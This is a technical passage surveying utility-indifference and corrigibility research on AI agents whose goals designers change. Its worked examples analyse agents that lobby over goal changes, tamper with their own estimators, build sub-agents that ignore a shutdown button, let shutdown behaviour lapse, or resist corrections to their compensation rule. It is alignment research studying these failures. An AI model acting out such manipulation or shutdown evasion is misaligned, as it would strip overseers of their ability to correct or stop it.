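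The drawback is that the agent now cares how X turns out. Suppose that destroying staples starts to count half after the fourth staple instead of the fifth. The agent expects 10 if X is +1 and 9.5 if X is −1, an average of 9.75, so it would give up to a quarter of a point to guarantee +1. This does no harm if the agent can't influence X, but it can influence a decision by its designers. *Learning values versus indifference* describes the general trade-off. An agent that is uncertain about its values wants to learn more about them and to protect the learning process, but it also has a motive to manipulate them. An indifferent agent has no motive to learn about its values or to manipulate them.

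The repair also leaves the agent willing to make some strange trades. On the first day a staple is worth zero on average, so the agent would let somebody destroy every staple in the world in return for one extra paperclip.

### Equipment for a goal that is about to end

The agent can waste resources even when no trader is involved. In one of Holtman's car-factory simulations, the agent gets a single chance to stop production for one step and upgrade its line from 10 petrol cars per step to 20. After step 6, people press the button that ends petrol production. If the chance comes at step 3, the agent gives up 10 cars and then makes 30 extra ones. At step 5 it breaks even. At step 6 the agent still upgrades, giving up 10 cars worth 20 points, and never uses the new line.

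The agent knows exactly when people will press the button. It upgrades anyway because its compensation is based on what an agent that kept the petrol goal would have earned with the better line.

The agent also passes up investments that would help with its next goal. In a companion simulation, it can use step 3 to upgrade its production of electric cars, which are worth 1 point each. It refuses an upgrade to 15 or 20 cars per step but accepts one to 25, because making electric cars then earns more points than making petrol cars even under the old goal. The upgrade to 20 would have lost the agent 20 points once and added 10 cars in every step after the press.

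Holtman repeated the experiment in the paper on uploaded goals, with an upgrade to 16 petrol cars, and compared the compensated agent with two uncompensated ones. The uncompensated agent with a lobbying power of 0.2 upgraded at steps 3 to 5 but not later, when it couldn't recover the cost. The one with a lobbying power of 0.5 upgraded at every step tested, from 3 to 8, because it could delay the update long enough to profit from the new line. So an agent that plans for updates may avoid waste by delaying them.

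Holtman calls the compensated agent's behaviour "bureaucratic blindness". A well-run government agency may keep granting subsidies for solar panels until the day the policy changes, even if its staff know the subsidies are failing. Holtman sees this blindness as a way to keep the people at the top in control, and accepts the inefficiency for the sake of safety.

A single update makes at most one production line useless, but the loss from many updates depends on how quickly they come. Suppose an agent can either make 10 items in a step or spend the step on tools that double its output of one product. Every change of goal calls for a new product and makes the old tools useless.

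- If the goal changes every five steps, the agent spends one step on tools and makes 80 items in the other four, against 50 without tools.
- If it changes every two steps, the agent makes 20 items either way.
- If it changes every step, the agent spends nearly all its time on tools that it never uses.

Over 100 steps with a change after each, this agent makes at most 20 items, all in the last two steps. An agent that never bought tools would make 1,000. The compensated agent still finishes with 1,980 points, the score for buying tools once and making 20 items in each of the other 99 steps.

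Neglect does similar damage. In another simulation, Holtman added a process that destroys the equipment for electric cars at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3 to prevent it. The uncompensated agent did this, but the compensated agent didn't and made nothing from step 10 on. Holtman's remedy was to subtract 10,000 points whenever the value of the next goal would fall below 5, and with this penalty the agent protected the equipment. The penalty works because the designers know the next goal in advance. In a long chain, they would have to set such a minimum for goals they haven't thought of yet.

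A goal change can also leave behind a production line that keeps working for the old goal. Holtman let the agent build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent, choosing between two versions that cost the same. One obeys a stop signal, and the other makes petrol cars regardless. The compensated agent had no preference between them. After the stop button is pressed, an unstoppable line makes 10 unwanted cars per step, which count −20, while the main line earns 10. Each later goal could add another such line.

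The penalty prevented this too, but it wouldn't prevent a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because the new goal counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer sub-agents they can redirect, since their own plans may change, and suggests making stoppable components the cheapest ones on the market. Giving the agent only 90% of each compensation term also made it choose the stoppable line, but brought back a weak incentive to lobby.

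### Errors in the estimates

So far the compensation terms have been exact, but a real agent would have to estimate both goal values. Its true gain from a change is then

(error in the old goal's value) − (error in the new goal's value),

where an error is the estimate minus the true value.

In the earlier example, V_u is 10, V_v is 4, and the correct term is +6. If the estimator puts V_u at 10.01, the term is 6.01 and the agent gains 0.01 from the change. This gives it little motive to cause the change, because doing so would usually lose it more than 0.01. But an agent that could cause 1,000 such changes would gain 10 points, as much as it could have earned from u in the first place. If causing each change loses it less than 0.01, the agent comes out ahead every time. If the estimator instead puts V_v at 4.01, the term is 5.99 and the agent loses 0.01 at each change. Over 1,000 changes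 it loses 10 points, so it has an equally strong motive to prevent them.

Errors that stay the same for each goal cancel along the chain, except those for the first and last goals, much as they do in an immediate return to an old goal. Errors add up if they depend on how long the agent has held the goal. For example, an estimator might be too optimistic about untried goals and become accurate with practice. The agent would then lose a little at every change, even if the goals kept repeating.

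Random errors that average zero do much less harm than a constant bias. If each change brings an independent error of about 0.01 in either direction, the total after 1,000 changes is typically about 0.3, whereas a constant bias of 0.01 would add up to 10. This assumes that the agent can't choose when changes happen. An agent that could tell when the errors favoured it would cause changes only at those times, which would turn random errors into a steady gain.

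Whether the agent acts on a bias depends on how it makes decisions. If it plans with the same estimates that determine its compensation, every change looks neutral to it, and it has no motive to cause or prevent one. The motive appears if the compensation comes from a quick estimate and the plans from a better one. It also appears in an agent that learns by trial and error from the scores it actually receives, because changes that pay too much will teach it to seek more of them. (An agent that can alter its own estimator has a more direct way to profit.)

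Discounting limits the total. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a change at every step, a bias of 0.01 per change adds up to at most 0.1. With a factor of 0.999, the limit is again 10.

Holtman's simulations include a compensation term with a much larger error. It calculates the goal values from one step too early, so it counts the agent's last action again. If the agent made 9 petrol cars in that step, they count +18 under the old goal and −18 under the new one, and the agent receives an unearned bonus of 36 points. This bonus is worth more if it comes early, because later points count for less. With a lobbying power of 1 or more, the agent lobbied for an earlier button press, while at 0.2 and 0.5 it did not try to change the timing.

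That simulation had only one press, so the agent could affect only when it received the bonus. If people could also change the goal back, the agent could use the same faulty formula to gain points repeatedly. An electric car is worth 1 point under both goals, so an agent that had just made electric cars would lose nothing when the goal changed back. It would gain about 36 points from every round trip, compared with 20 for a normal step of petrol production.

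### Goals that change continuously

*Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* raises the possibility of continuous change but doesn't calculate what happens if the compensation is slightly wrong each time. The calculation below is new and is derived from the definition of the compensation term.

Suppose an agent makes y units of some product. It earns x points for each unit and pays a cost of y²/2, so its score is xy − y²/2. The best choice is y = x, which makes the goal value

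V(x) = x²/2.

The designers now change x by a small amount d. The value changes by

V(x + d) − V(x) = xd + d²/2.

Exact compensation subtracts all of this, so nothing is left over however often x changes. But designers who expect many tiny changes might want to avoid working out a new plan each time. They could compensate by the slope alone, subtracting only xd, which is what the change would be worth if the agent kept its old plan of making x units. This leaves out d²/2, the agent's gain from adapting its plan to the new goal.

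The agent keeps this leftover whether x goes up or down. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, the value rises by 0.105 and the compensation, based on the slope, subtracts 0.1, leaving 0.005. If x then falls back to 1, the value falls by 0.105 and the compensation adds 0.11, leaving another 0.005. The agent gains 0.01 from the round trip. In other examples too, the leftover can't be negative as long as the compensation is based on the old plan, because the best plan for the new goal is at least as good for that goal as the old plan. The agent therefore never loses from a change and will often want one.

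Its total gain depends on how x moves. If x drifts from 1 to 2 in N equal steps, each step adds 1/(2N²), for a total of 1/(2N). If x instead jumps up and down by 0.1, each jump adds 0.005, and the total grows with the number of jumps.

| Number of changes | Left over from a steady drift from 1 to 2 | Left over from jumps of 0.1 up and down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
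| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 5 |

Smooth drift is therefore safe even with the crude method, if the updates are frequent enough. The goal of Armstrong's discounting agent probably drifts smoothly, because it changes with time. Jitter is not safe, and more frequent updates don't always help. If x moves at random and each step has size 1/√N, as in a random walk observed at ever shorter intervals, the total left after N steps is N × 1/(2N) = 0.5, however large N is. The same term appears in Itô's formula, which describes functions of randomly moving quantities.

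A goal that follows evidence moves in this jittery way. One example is the goal of Armstrong and Åslund's agent, which pursues an average of its possible goals. The leftover is limited in this case because beliefs settle as evidence comes in, but it has no such limit when designers keep changing their minds. If x is a probability that starts at 50%, then on average the squares of its movements add up to at most 0.25, so slope compensation leaves at most 0.125 in total.

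## Compensation that depends on the agent's own behaviour and estimates

In most of the calculations so far, an outside observer with a good model of the world could have worked out the compensation terms. In practice the agent works them out itself, and its own choices affect the answer. The value it gets under a new goal depends on how it behaves after the change, and its behaviour beforehand may decide whether the change happens. The estimator that calculates the compensation is also part of the agent, so a capable agent could alter it.

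### The agent's forecast of its own performance

For the new goal, the earlier examples mostly subtracted V_v(h), the score of an agent that pursues v well. Armstrong and O'Rourke subtract what the agent itself is going to earn. In Definition 16 of the 2018 version of their paper, an agent has the goal u up to a known time t and the goal v afterwards. Just after the change it receives

C = V_u(h) − A_v(h),

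where A_v(h) is the score on v that the agent's own policy, its rule for choosing actions, will earn from history h on. The agent chooses its policy to maximise v + C.

The agent needs its policy to calculate C and needs C to choose its policy, but this is not circular because C depends only on what the agent does after the change. By then C is a constant that the agent has already received, so the later part of its policy maximises v whatever C is. This determines A_v(h) for every history at which the change could come, and therefore determines C. The agent can then choose its earlier actions.

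Their Theorem 17 is that the agent's actions up to time t are optimal for u and its later actions are optimal for v. Before the change, the agent expects

E[A_v(h)] + E[V_u(h)] − E[A_v(h)] = E[V_u(h)],

averaged over the histories that its actions might lead to. Whatever it is going to earn on v, the compensation deducts. What remains is the score of an agent that behaves like this one until the change and then pursues u well, and the way to make that as high as possible is to pursue u from the start.

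An agent can't gain extra compensation by planning to be lazy if the forecast must match what it will do. In the running example, V_u is 10 and the agent can earn 4 on v if it works, or 1 if it doesn't. A forecast of laziness gives a term of 10 − 1 = +9, and if the agent then worked, it would finish with 13. But working still earns more than idling once the agent has the 9 points, so it would work and the forecast would be false. The only forecast that the agent will carry out is 4, which gives the usual +6.

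When more changes are coming, the forecast has to cover those too. The paperclip agent that subtracted only the staples it would really make finished with 19 points instead of 15. Designers can avoid this by subtracting V_v(h), or by keeping the agent's own policy and counting everything it will earn on the outer objective. Here that is 3 points for thumbtacks plus the +5 for the change to w, which is again 8. The second method puts one forecast inside another, because at the change to v the agent must predict both what it will do under w and what compensation it will calculate for itself when w arrives.

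The choice between the agent's own policy and the best possible one matters when the agent makes mistakes. Suppose a perfect agent would score 10 on u and 4 on v, while the real agent would score only 8 and 3.

| Values in the compensation term | Term | Score if the goal changes | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for u, own policy for v | 10 − 3 = +7 | 10 | 8 |
| Best policy for both | 10 − 4 = +6 | 9 | 8 |
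| Own policy for both | 8 − 3 = +5 | 8 | 8 |

The first row is Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition. They assume an agent that maximises perfectly, which makes the three rows equal. With this compensation, the imperfect agent here would give up almost 2 points to cause the change. The second row is neutral only if the agent falls short of the maximum by the same amount under every goal. The third row is always neutral, and it seems to be what Armstrong had in mind in the 2017 post, where each of the two values is conditional on its corresponding policy.

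The best-policy version has some advantages. The agent can calculate it from a model of the world, without forecasting its own mistakes, and it gives the agent some reason to prepare. If the agent could raise its score on v from 3 to 4 by giving up half a point of u to practise, the agent in the second row would go from 9 to 9.5 and would practise, while the agent in the third row would go from 8 to 7.5 and wouldn't.

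### Why an agent cannot fully vouch for its later self

An agent that forecasts its own performance also faces a logical problem that a better model of the world wouldn't solve. Löb's theorem, proved by Martin Löb in 1955, applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof in this system, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. A system that could prove this about every statement could prove everything, including falsehoods, so no consistent system of this kind can prove that all its own proofs are right.

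An agent that acts only on what it can prove would like to work out A_v(h) by reasoning as follows. "My later self will take an action only after proving that it is good for v. Whatever my later self proves is true. So my later self will do well on v." If the later self reasons in the same system, the agent can't prove the second step. It could instead do all its later reasoning about v before the change, but it would have to do this for every situation it might meet.

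The agent may still be indifferent to the change if it counts only the score on v that it can guarantee, which is 0. Its compensation term is then 10 − 0 = +10, and it expects 10 with or without the change. But it actually earns 4 on v and finishes with 14, so an agent that learned from experience would come to want changes.

One workaround is for each later self to use a slightly weaker formal system, which the system before it can prove sound. An agent that expects ten changes then needs ten successively weaker systems, and no finite number is enough if the changes never end. An agent that works with probabilities can avoid the strict form of the problem, since it can be 99% sure of its later judgement without proving it sound. It still needs sensible probabilities for its own future estimates. Armstrong's *Double Corrigibility* requires an estimator that can "say sensible things about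 itself" and about any estimator that might replace it, but doesn't explain how to build one.

### Changes that the agent brings on itself

People often change an agent's goal because of something the agent did. An agent that knows this has a motive, under its current values, to influence which values it gets next. Armstrong called this motivated value selection in a 2015 paper.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that hands out wristbands at an event and then serves drinks. Wristbands are meant for attendees who are mature enough to drink. Half of the attendees look mature, and appearance is a correct guide two times in three. A human checks one ID in a hundred, corrects any mistake and fines the robot 1 point for each one. Later the robot gains 1 point for serving a drink to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without.

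If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look mature, it expects ½ − 1/300, or about 0.50 per attendee. If it gives one to everybody, it expects 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99, so that is what it does.

Compensation removes this motive if we treat the start of drink service as a change of goal. Under the new goal, a person with a wristband is worth 1 point and a person without one is worth 0, so the compensation terms are −1 and 0. These cancel the points, and the robot expects its final score to consist only of its fines. The fines average 1/300 if it judges by looks and 1/200 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it judges by looks.

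The same cancellation makes a change of goal useless as a penalty. Suppose an agent expects 10 points of u, or 12 if it steals some parts. Its designers announce that if it steals, they will catch it and switch it to a goal that is worth 0 whatever happens.

| | Behaves | Steals and is switched |
|---|---|---|
| Without compensation | 10 | 0 |
| With compensation | 10 | 0 + (12 − 0) = 12 |

The compensated agent steals because an attempted theft is worth as much to it as a successful one. It never gets to use the parts, but its compensation includes everything it would have gained with them in the no-change branch. Switching the agent still prevents further harm, which was the purpose of the detonator in Armstrong's 2010 scenario, but the threat of the switch has no effect on what the agent does beforehand. Even if designers correct an agent for 20 offences, those corrections give it no reason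 to avoid the next one.

Designers could add a fine for theft to the switch. A fine of 3 points leaves the thief with 9, so it does better by behaving. But if it can disable the theft detector for half a point, it can steal and finish with 11.5. Any fine large enough to deter the agent also gives it a motive to avoid being caught, which compensation was supposed to remove. Counting theft as a loss in the goal itself would be better, but the designers would have to do this again in every later goal, because the agent stops acting on a goal when it drops it.

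### Choosing when the change happens

An agent that can't profit from a change might still profit by choosing the circumstances in which it happens. The researcher Jessica Taylor raised this problem in the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*, first against a design that gives fixed weights of one half to the worlds where somebody presses the button and the worlds where nobody does. Suppose an AI receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, with each number equally likely, and can turn each unit into a paperclip or, after pressing the button, a staple. If it presses only when it has 10 units, its expected value under the design is ½ × 5 + ½ × 10 = 7.5, although it has only 5.5 units on average.

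Armstrong replied that compensation doesn't have this flaw, because the agent calculates it after seeing how many units it has. With n units, both goals are worth n, so the compensation is zero and the agent gains nothing by pressing.

Taylor then changed the example so that the AI couldn't see the number. The AI builds a sub-agent and goes to sleep for the rest of the game. The sub-agent receives the 1 to 10 units, which are now useful only for paperclips. The sub-agent can press a button that changes the sleeping AI's goal from paperclips (u) to staples (v), and it can make 42 staples without using any units. If the sub-agent never presses the button, the AI expects 5.5 paperclips.

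Suppose instead that the sub-agent presses the button when it receives 5 units or fewer. If u → u means only that the goal stayed the same, then it covers the worlds with 6 to 10 units, which average 8 paperclips. The AI's expected score is

½ × 8 + ½ × (42 + 8 − 42) = 8.

The sub-agent has put all the bad luck into the worlds with a press, and the compensation in those worlds is based on the lucky worlds.

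With Armstrong's corrected definition, u → u covers only the worlds with a failed press. In those worlds the sub-agent has 1 to 5 units, so it makes 3 paperclips on average. The compensated worlds then score 42 + 3 − 42 = 3 on average, and the expected score is ½ × 3 + ½ × 8 = 5.5.

The no-change branch must include the press because the AI is asleep, and a press is its only evidence that the sub-agent had few units. Once the branch includes it, no rule for pressing helps. If the sub-agent pressed on every number except 10, the faulty calculation would give 10, and the corrected one would give 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 again. This assumes that the sub-agent makes paperclips when the press fails. If it made staples anyway, the pressed worlds would be worth 0, and the AI would expect only 4 under the earlier rule.

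A coin that the agent can't affect decides whether a press fails. Taylor pointed out that it therefore makes no difference whether the agent treats failure as something it has learned or as something imposed from outside. The corrected agent still bets at any odds that it will never adopt v, and indifference seems to bring some oddity of this kind. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that an agent can't coherently and robustly be indifferent to an event such as its own shutdown and also make sane bets. A bet here means a choice between actions that leave the probability of the event unchanged.

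Armstrong ran into the same manipulation when he tried to do without failed presses. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, an AI holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning, and people are equally likely to give it goal u or goal v. If the ticket wins, the AI can raise the value of the chosen goal to 1. If it loses, u is worth 0 and v 0.5. So u is worth 0.1 on average and v 0.55.

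Suppose compensation sets the value of v equal to the expected value of u in the worlds where people choose u. The AI can then arrange for people to choose u if and only if the ticket wins. This makes u worth 1 whenever people choose it, so v is also worth 1, and the AI expects 1 point in every world, including the 90% in which the ticket loses.

A failed-press definition would block this manipulation. If the current goal is u and the signal for v comes only after a losing ticket, then the ticket has also lost in the branch where the signal fails, and u is worth 0 there. The AI expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, the same as if it had left people alone. Armstrong's alternative, stratified indifference, sorts worlds by what people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action. By that measure, the manipulation lowers the AI's expected score from 0.325 to 0.3. But the AI no longer cares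 what people actually choose, so it has no particular reason to preserve the mechanism that lets them choose.

### Altering the estimator

In the exchange with Taylor, Armstrong conceded that under the original scheme the agent can gain by changing the procedure that estimates the probabilities, though not by shifting probability between worlds. If it knows that a change from u to v is coming, it will want an estimator that rates u too high and v too low.

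Designers could try to prevent this by fixing the estimator at the start, but its estimates would become outdated as the agent learns. If the fixed estimator puts the value of v at 4 and the agent later finds out that it can earn 7, the agent will receive 3 points too much compensation for the change. Compensation has to reflect the agent's current beliefs, so the estimator has to be able to change.

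*Example of double indifference* describes an agent whose goal changes from u to v before somebody tosses a coin. Heads is worth 1 under u and 0 under v, and tails is the reverse. The agent's estimator treats the coin as fair, so both goals are worth ½, the compensation term is 0 and the agent expects ½. Before the goal changes, the agent can switch to an estimator that is certain of heads. Under that estimator u is worth 1 and v is worth 0, so the compensation term becomes +1. The agent judges the switch by its present estimates, under which v is still worth ½, so it expects 1½ and switches.

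An agent can gain from a bad estimator even when it leads to bad decisions. Suppose the agent will also be able to take a bet, under either goal, that has a stake of 0.4 points and returns 1 on tails. With the fair estimator, it takes the bet and expects 0.6 in total. With the estimator that is certain of heads, it refuses the bet and still expects 1.5. The fair estimator would be better for the agent only if bad decisions lost it more points than the compensation brought in. In a chain, the agent can be compensated repeatedly, so a distortion that loses it 0.3 points once and adds 0.1 to each compensation term gives a net gain from the fourth change on.

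### Compensating for changes of estimator

Armstrong's remedy is to make the agent also indifferent to how a new estimator changes its compensation. The simplest approach, cancelling every effect of switching estimators as ordinary compensation does for goals, would go too far because the agent would gain nothing from a more accurate estimator.

*Double Corrigibility* was a first attempt to cancel only part of the effect. Its correction is the total compensation the agent expects if it keeps its estimator, minus the total it expects if it switches. But a better estimator can also raise compensation legitimately. Suppose it would help the agent earn 12 instead of 10 on u, while v stays at 4. The compensation at the change rises from 6 to 8, the correction subtracts 2, and the agent expects 10 whether it switches or not.

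*Double indifference is better indifference* replaced this with a comparison that assumes the switch in both halves. Call the present estimator E and the new one E′. When the agent switches, it receives an extra term D, which it works out with E in these steps:

1. It estimates the future compensation that E′ will award.
2. It estimates what the compensation would be if E did the pricing but the agent still used E′ to make its decisions.
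3. It subtracts the first figure from the second.

In the example with 12 points, both figures are 8, so D is zero and the agent keeps the benefit of the better estimator. In the coin example, the estimator that assigns probability 1 to heads would give +1 and the fair estimator would give 0, so D is −1.

The table adds an estimator that is well informed but biased. It predicts the toss correctly 90% of the time, and its only mistakes are predicting heads when the coin lands tails. The agent refuses the bet when this estimator predicts heads and accepts when it predicts tails.

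| Estimator | Points on v, including the bet | Compensation | D | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Certain of heads | 0.50 | +1 | −1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Informed but biased | 0.74 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

With D in place, the agent no longer wants the estimator that is certain of heads but wants the informed one, because the agent would make better bets with that one. Without the bet, all three totals would be 0.50. The agent would have no decisions left to make, so it would have no reason to protect its estimator either.

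This version of D still has a loophole that lets the agent gain by temporarily adopting a false belief. Suppose the agent switches from the fair estimator to one that assigns probability 1 to heads, then switches back before it has any decisions to make. D is zero for the first switch, because the fair estimator will be calculating the compensation by the time the goal changes. For the second switch, the estimator that assigns probability 1 to heads calculates D. By its estimate, the correct compensation is +1 but the fair estimator will award 0, so it gives the agent +1.

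The full definition therefore also subtracts all the later D terms the agent expects. On the way out, the agent now receives −1, which cancels the +1 on the way back.

### When ordinary compensation is enough

The agent doesn't need D if its estimators are sequentially unbiased. For any earlier estimator E_i, any later one E_j and any quantity X, this means that

E_i(E_j(X)) = E_i(X).

The agent expects its later estimate, on average, to equal its current one. This is conservation of expected evidence, applied to everything the agent might estimate.

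The proof starts with one goal change and one possible switch of estimator before it, from E_i to E_j. There is no later D to subtract, so D is the compensation as E_i would price it minus the compensation that E_i expects E_j to award. The second of these is

E_i( E_j(u | u → u) − E_j(v | u → v) ),

where both inner estimates assume that the agent uses E_j. By the condition, E_i can replace the nested estimates, which turns the expression into the first figure, so D is zero. The switch before that one then has no later D to subtract either, and the argument repeats back to the start. Since the formulas are linear, Armstrong extends the result to any number of goal changes, subject to convergence.

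For example, suppose the agent will get a hint about the coin that is right 90% of the time, and will be 90% confident in it. After a hint of heads, u is worth 0.8 more than v, and after a hint of tails, 0.8 less. The compensation terms are +0.8 and −0.8, which average to zero, so compensation gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid the hint. The agent still wants the hint because it raises the value of the bet from 0.1 to 0.25.

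An agent that only learns from evidence by Bayes' rule meets the condition. Switching from the fair estimator to the one that is certain of heads violates it, because under the fair estimator the chance of heads is ½ but the expected value of the successor's estimate is 1. The result therefore applies only if the design rules out such switches, which may be available to an agent that can rewrite its own estimator. Armstrong considered this a realistic danger, because any real estimator is a limited approximation that an agent might reasonably want to replace.

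*The best value indifference method so far* applies a similar test to single actions, for an agent still learning which reward function is correct. An action is unbiased if the agent's current beliefs about the reward function equal the average of the beliefs it will hold after the action. The method measures how far each action departs from this and uses the difference to correct the agent's beliefs, so that the agent can't benefit from a biasing action that brings no further information.

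### How large the extra terms can get

Without sequential unbiasedness, the agent needs the D terms, and Armstrong left a full discussion of their convergence to another post. The terms might be very large even when the number of possible switches is finite. Let M be the largest correction that any single switch requires before the agent subtracts later D terms. The last D is then at most M. Each earlier D may also have to offset all the later ones, so the bound doubles with each step back. With ten switches, the first D could be as large as 512M.

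The terms stay far below that upper bound if the estimators agree about the future. Each D then offsets the later ones exactly, and all the D terms from any point on add up to at most M. The large values can occur only if successive estimators disagree about each other's future corrections, but disagreement between estimators is the reason for including D.

For an endless series of switches, suppose that no D exceeds some bound B, with one possible switch per step and a discount factor γ. Then

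B ≤ M + Bγ / (1 − γ),

which gives a finite bound only if γ is below ½. An agent with such a discount factor would value a point three steps away at less than an eighth of a point now, which is far too short-sighted for most purposes. With a factor of 0.9, the inequality doesn't limit B at all. The terms might still converge, but proving it would take an argument about how much successive estimators can disagree.

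## Updates that alter or remove the compensation rule

A permitted change replaces the agent's current goal with another and leaves the outer objective unchanged. Designers may eventually want to change the outer objective too, perhaps to fix a mistake in the compensation formula or to give a different group control over the updates. No compensation term covers this change, so the agent, like any maximiser, judges it by its effect on the score.

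### What the agent accepts and what it defends

The agent resists any change that bypasses the compensation, as Armstrong told a commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* who worried about saboteurs. It also resists accidental changes, such as random noise overwriting the memory that holds its goal. An agent that expects 10 points from u, and would score 0 if noise left it acting at random, would give up almost 10 points to keep its memory intact.

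In Holtman's design with the input terminal, the agent is likewise driven to preserve only the container function, not the goals that people upload.

The same drive leads an agent to protect a bad rule, because the rule is part of U. Armstrong admits that an agent with a stupid criterion for updating its goal will update it stupidly. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about agents that are uncertain of their goal and learn it from people. Such an agent accepts information about its goal but resists corrections to how it works out that goal. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and plan to express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The AI would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, it would resist.

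The paperclip agent with the goal-only reading of a failed change shows how strong the resistance can be. That agent expected 13 points, because it gave up 2 paperclips to prevent one of the two changes ahead. If its designers tried to install the permanent reading before it started work, it would give up as many as 3 points to stop the repair. The repaired agent would not prevent either change, and the faulty rule scores that outcome at 10. The repaired rule would award 15, but the agent judges the repair by the rule it has now.

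### Whether dropping the rule loses the agent anything

An agent will defend its compensation rule only if it expects to lose by dropping it. Armstrong and O'Rourke remark that an agent that deleted its compensation would neither gain nor lose expected reward. In the running example, an agent that keeps the rule expects 4 from v and 6 in compensation, for a total of 10. If it deletes the rule along with the change and goes on pursuing u, it also expects 10. Any small advantage, such as freeing some memory, would be enough to make it delete the rule.

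Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal. The term becomes V_u − (1 − ε)V_v, where ε is a small positive number, so the agent expects V_u + εV_v if the change goes through. They expect the agent to behave much as before. The table uses ε = 0.01.

| What the agent does | Value of the new goal | Expected score, full deduction | Expected score, 99% deduction |
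|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the rule and keeps u | – | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps the rule | 4 | 10 | 10.04 |
| Keeps the rule | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps the rule | −4 | 10 | 9.96 |

The repair works when the new goal has a positive value. It fails for a shutdown goal that is worth 0 whatever happens, and a new goal with a negative value gives the agent a reason to delete the rule. Designers could add a constant to every new goal so that the agent has a reason to keep the rule, but this would also give it a reason to cause the change. If they added 100 points to v, the agent would expect 11.04 points and would give up about 1 point to have its goal changed.

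The extra amounts add up along a chain. With 1,000 changes ahead and each new goal worth 4 points, the agent expects 50 points instead of 10. It would give up almost 40 points to keep the rule, but only 0.04 points to cause one more change. A long chain therefore makes the repair more effective, unless the agent can cause very many extra changes.

Neither version protects the deduction from an agent that learns from the points it actually receives. If v is worth 25, such an agent gets 25 points by letting the change go through and deleting only the compensation term, instead of about 10 if it keeps the term. An agent that evaluates future outcomes by its current objective has no such incentive, because that objective still includes the deduction.

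### Sub-agents and machinery that nobody maintains

In 2015, Soares and colleagues found the same weakness by considering an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent could make the machinery stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but it won't accept even a small loss on its normal goal to do so.

Suppose the stop function takes 0.01 points' worth of effort. The shutdown goal scores 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if the machinery keeps running.

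| Software for the machinery | Value of normal goal | Value of shutdown goal | Compensation at shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.99 | 0 | +9.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | +1,010 | 10 |

The compensation makes up for any damage to the shutdown goal, however large. Soares and colleagues prove in general that if one action is better for the normal goal by any margin, the agent takes it, no matter how much worse it is for the shutdown goal. The same holds when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

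They add that Armstrong's version of the method avoids this failure, but don't explain how. Armstrong's own lemma on preparation makes the agent indifferent to anything that affects only its next goal, which seems to lead to the same result.

The online encyclopedia Arbital's article on utility indifference describes the difficulty as a dilemma. If the objective contains a fixed offset, the agent won't approve of a later self that uses a different one. If the objective recalculates the offset, harm to the new goal cancels out, as with the machinery, and an AI that can rewrite itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

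Soares and colleagues don't know what the agent should give up instead. They want it to preserve its shutdown behaviour and otherwise pursue its normal goal, but these requirements conflict whenever preserving the behaviour uses resources. Telling the agent to preserve the behaviour no matter how many resources that takes would not work, because it would use a lot of them repeatedly verifying that it could still shut down.

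### A reward function inside the modelled world

Holtman attributes this result partly to how Soares and colleagues model the agent. In their model, the agent's objective lies outside the world it acts in, so nothing that happens in that world can damage the objective. Such an agent, which Holtman calls "Platonic", has no reason to protect its objective.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* divides each world state into the reward function r that the agent currently holds and everything else, x. An action can lead to a state with a different reward function s, and from then on the agent acts to maximise s. But when choosing the action, the agent uses r to score everything its later self will do. A later self that maximises s can score no higher by r than one that maximises r, so the agent has a reason to avoid the switch.

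Holtman proves that the agent also protects the goal it will adopt after the button press, as long as the press has some chance of happening. This is surprising, because the compensated agent doesn't care about its prospects under that goal. In the running example, the agent earns only 1 point of v if something corrupts the definition of v, so that the agent pursues the wrong thing after the change, or if something ruins the equipment for v.

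| What happens before the change | Earned on v | Deducted for v | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Something corrupts the definition of v | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Something ruins the equipment for v | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The deduction is the score of an imaginary agent that pursues v perfectly. Ruined equipment lowers both agents' scores, so the loss cancels out. A corrupted definition affects only the real agent, so that agent gives up as many as 3 points to prevent the corruption.

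This protection depends on how the designers define the deduction. Armstrong and O'Rourke deduct what the agent's own policy will earn, so a corrupted agent would lose only 1 point and would again expect 10, which is why their method needed a repair. Deducting the best possible score on v protects the rule without making the agent want the change, so it seems the better solution when the agent can calculate that score.

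The agent protects the behaviour that its reward function produces, not the function itself. In Holtman's car factory simulation, the agent could change one number in its reward function at step 3 without losing production. It was indifferent to changing the pre-press value of an electric car from 1 point to 0.5 or 1.5, because petrol cars, at 2 points, would still be the better choice. It refused to change the value to 2, 2.5 or 3. It was also indifferent to changing the post-press value of a petrol car from −2 to 0.5, but refused 1, 1.5 and 2.

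Small changes like these can let the function drift. Two functions may be equivalent only as long as the agent's model of the world is correct. If the factory could no longer build electric cars after the press, the agent would build nothing under the original function, but would build petrol cars under the altered one, which values them at 0.5. An agent that foresaw any chance of this would refuse the alteration, but an agent that learns may not foresee it. Holtman's proofs avoid drift by having the agent choose, among equally good actions, one that leaves the function unchanged.

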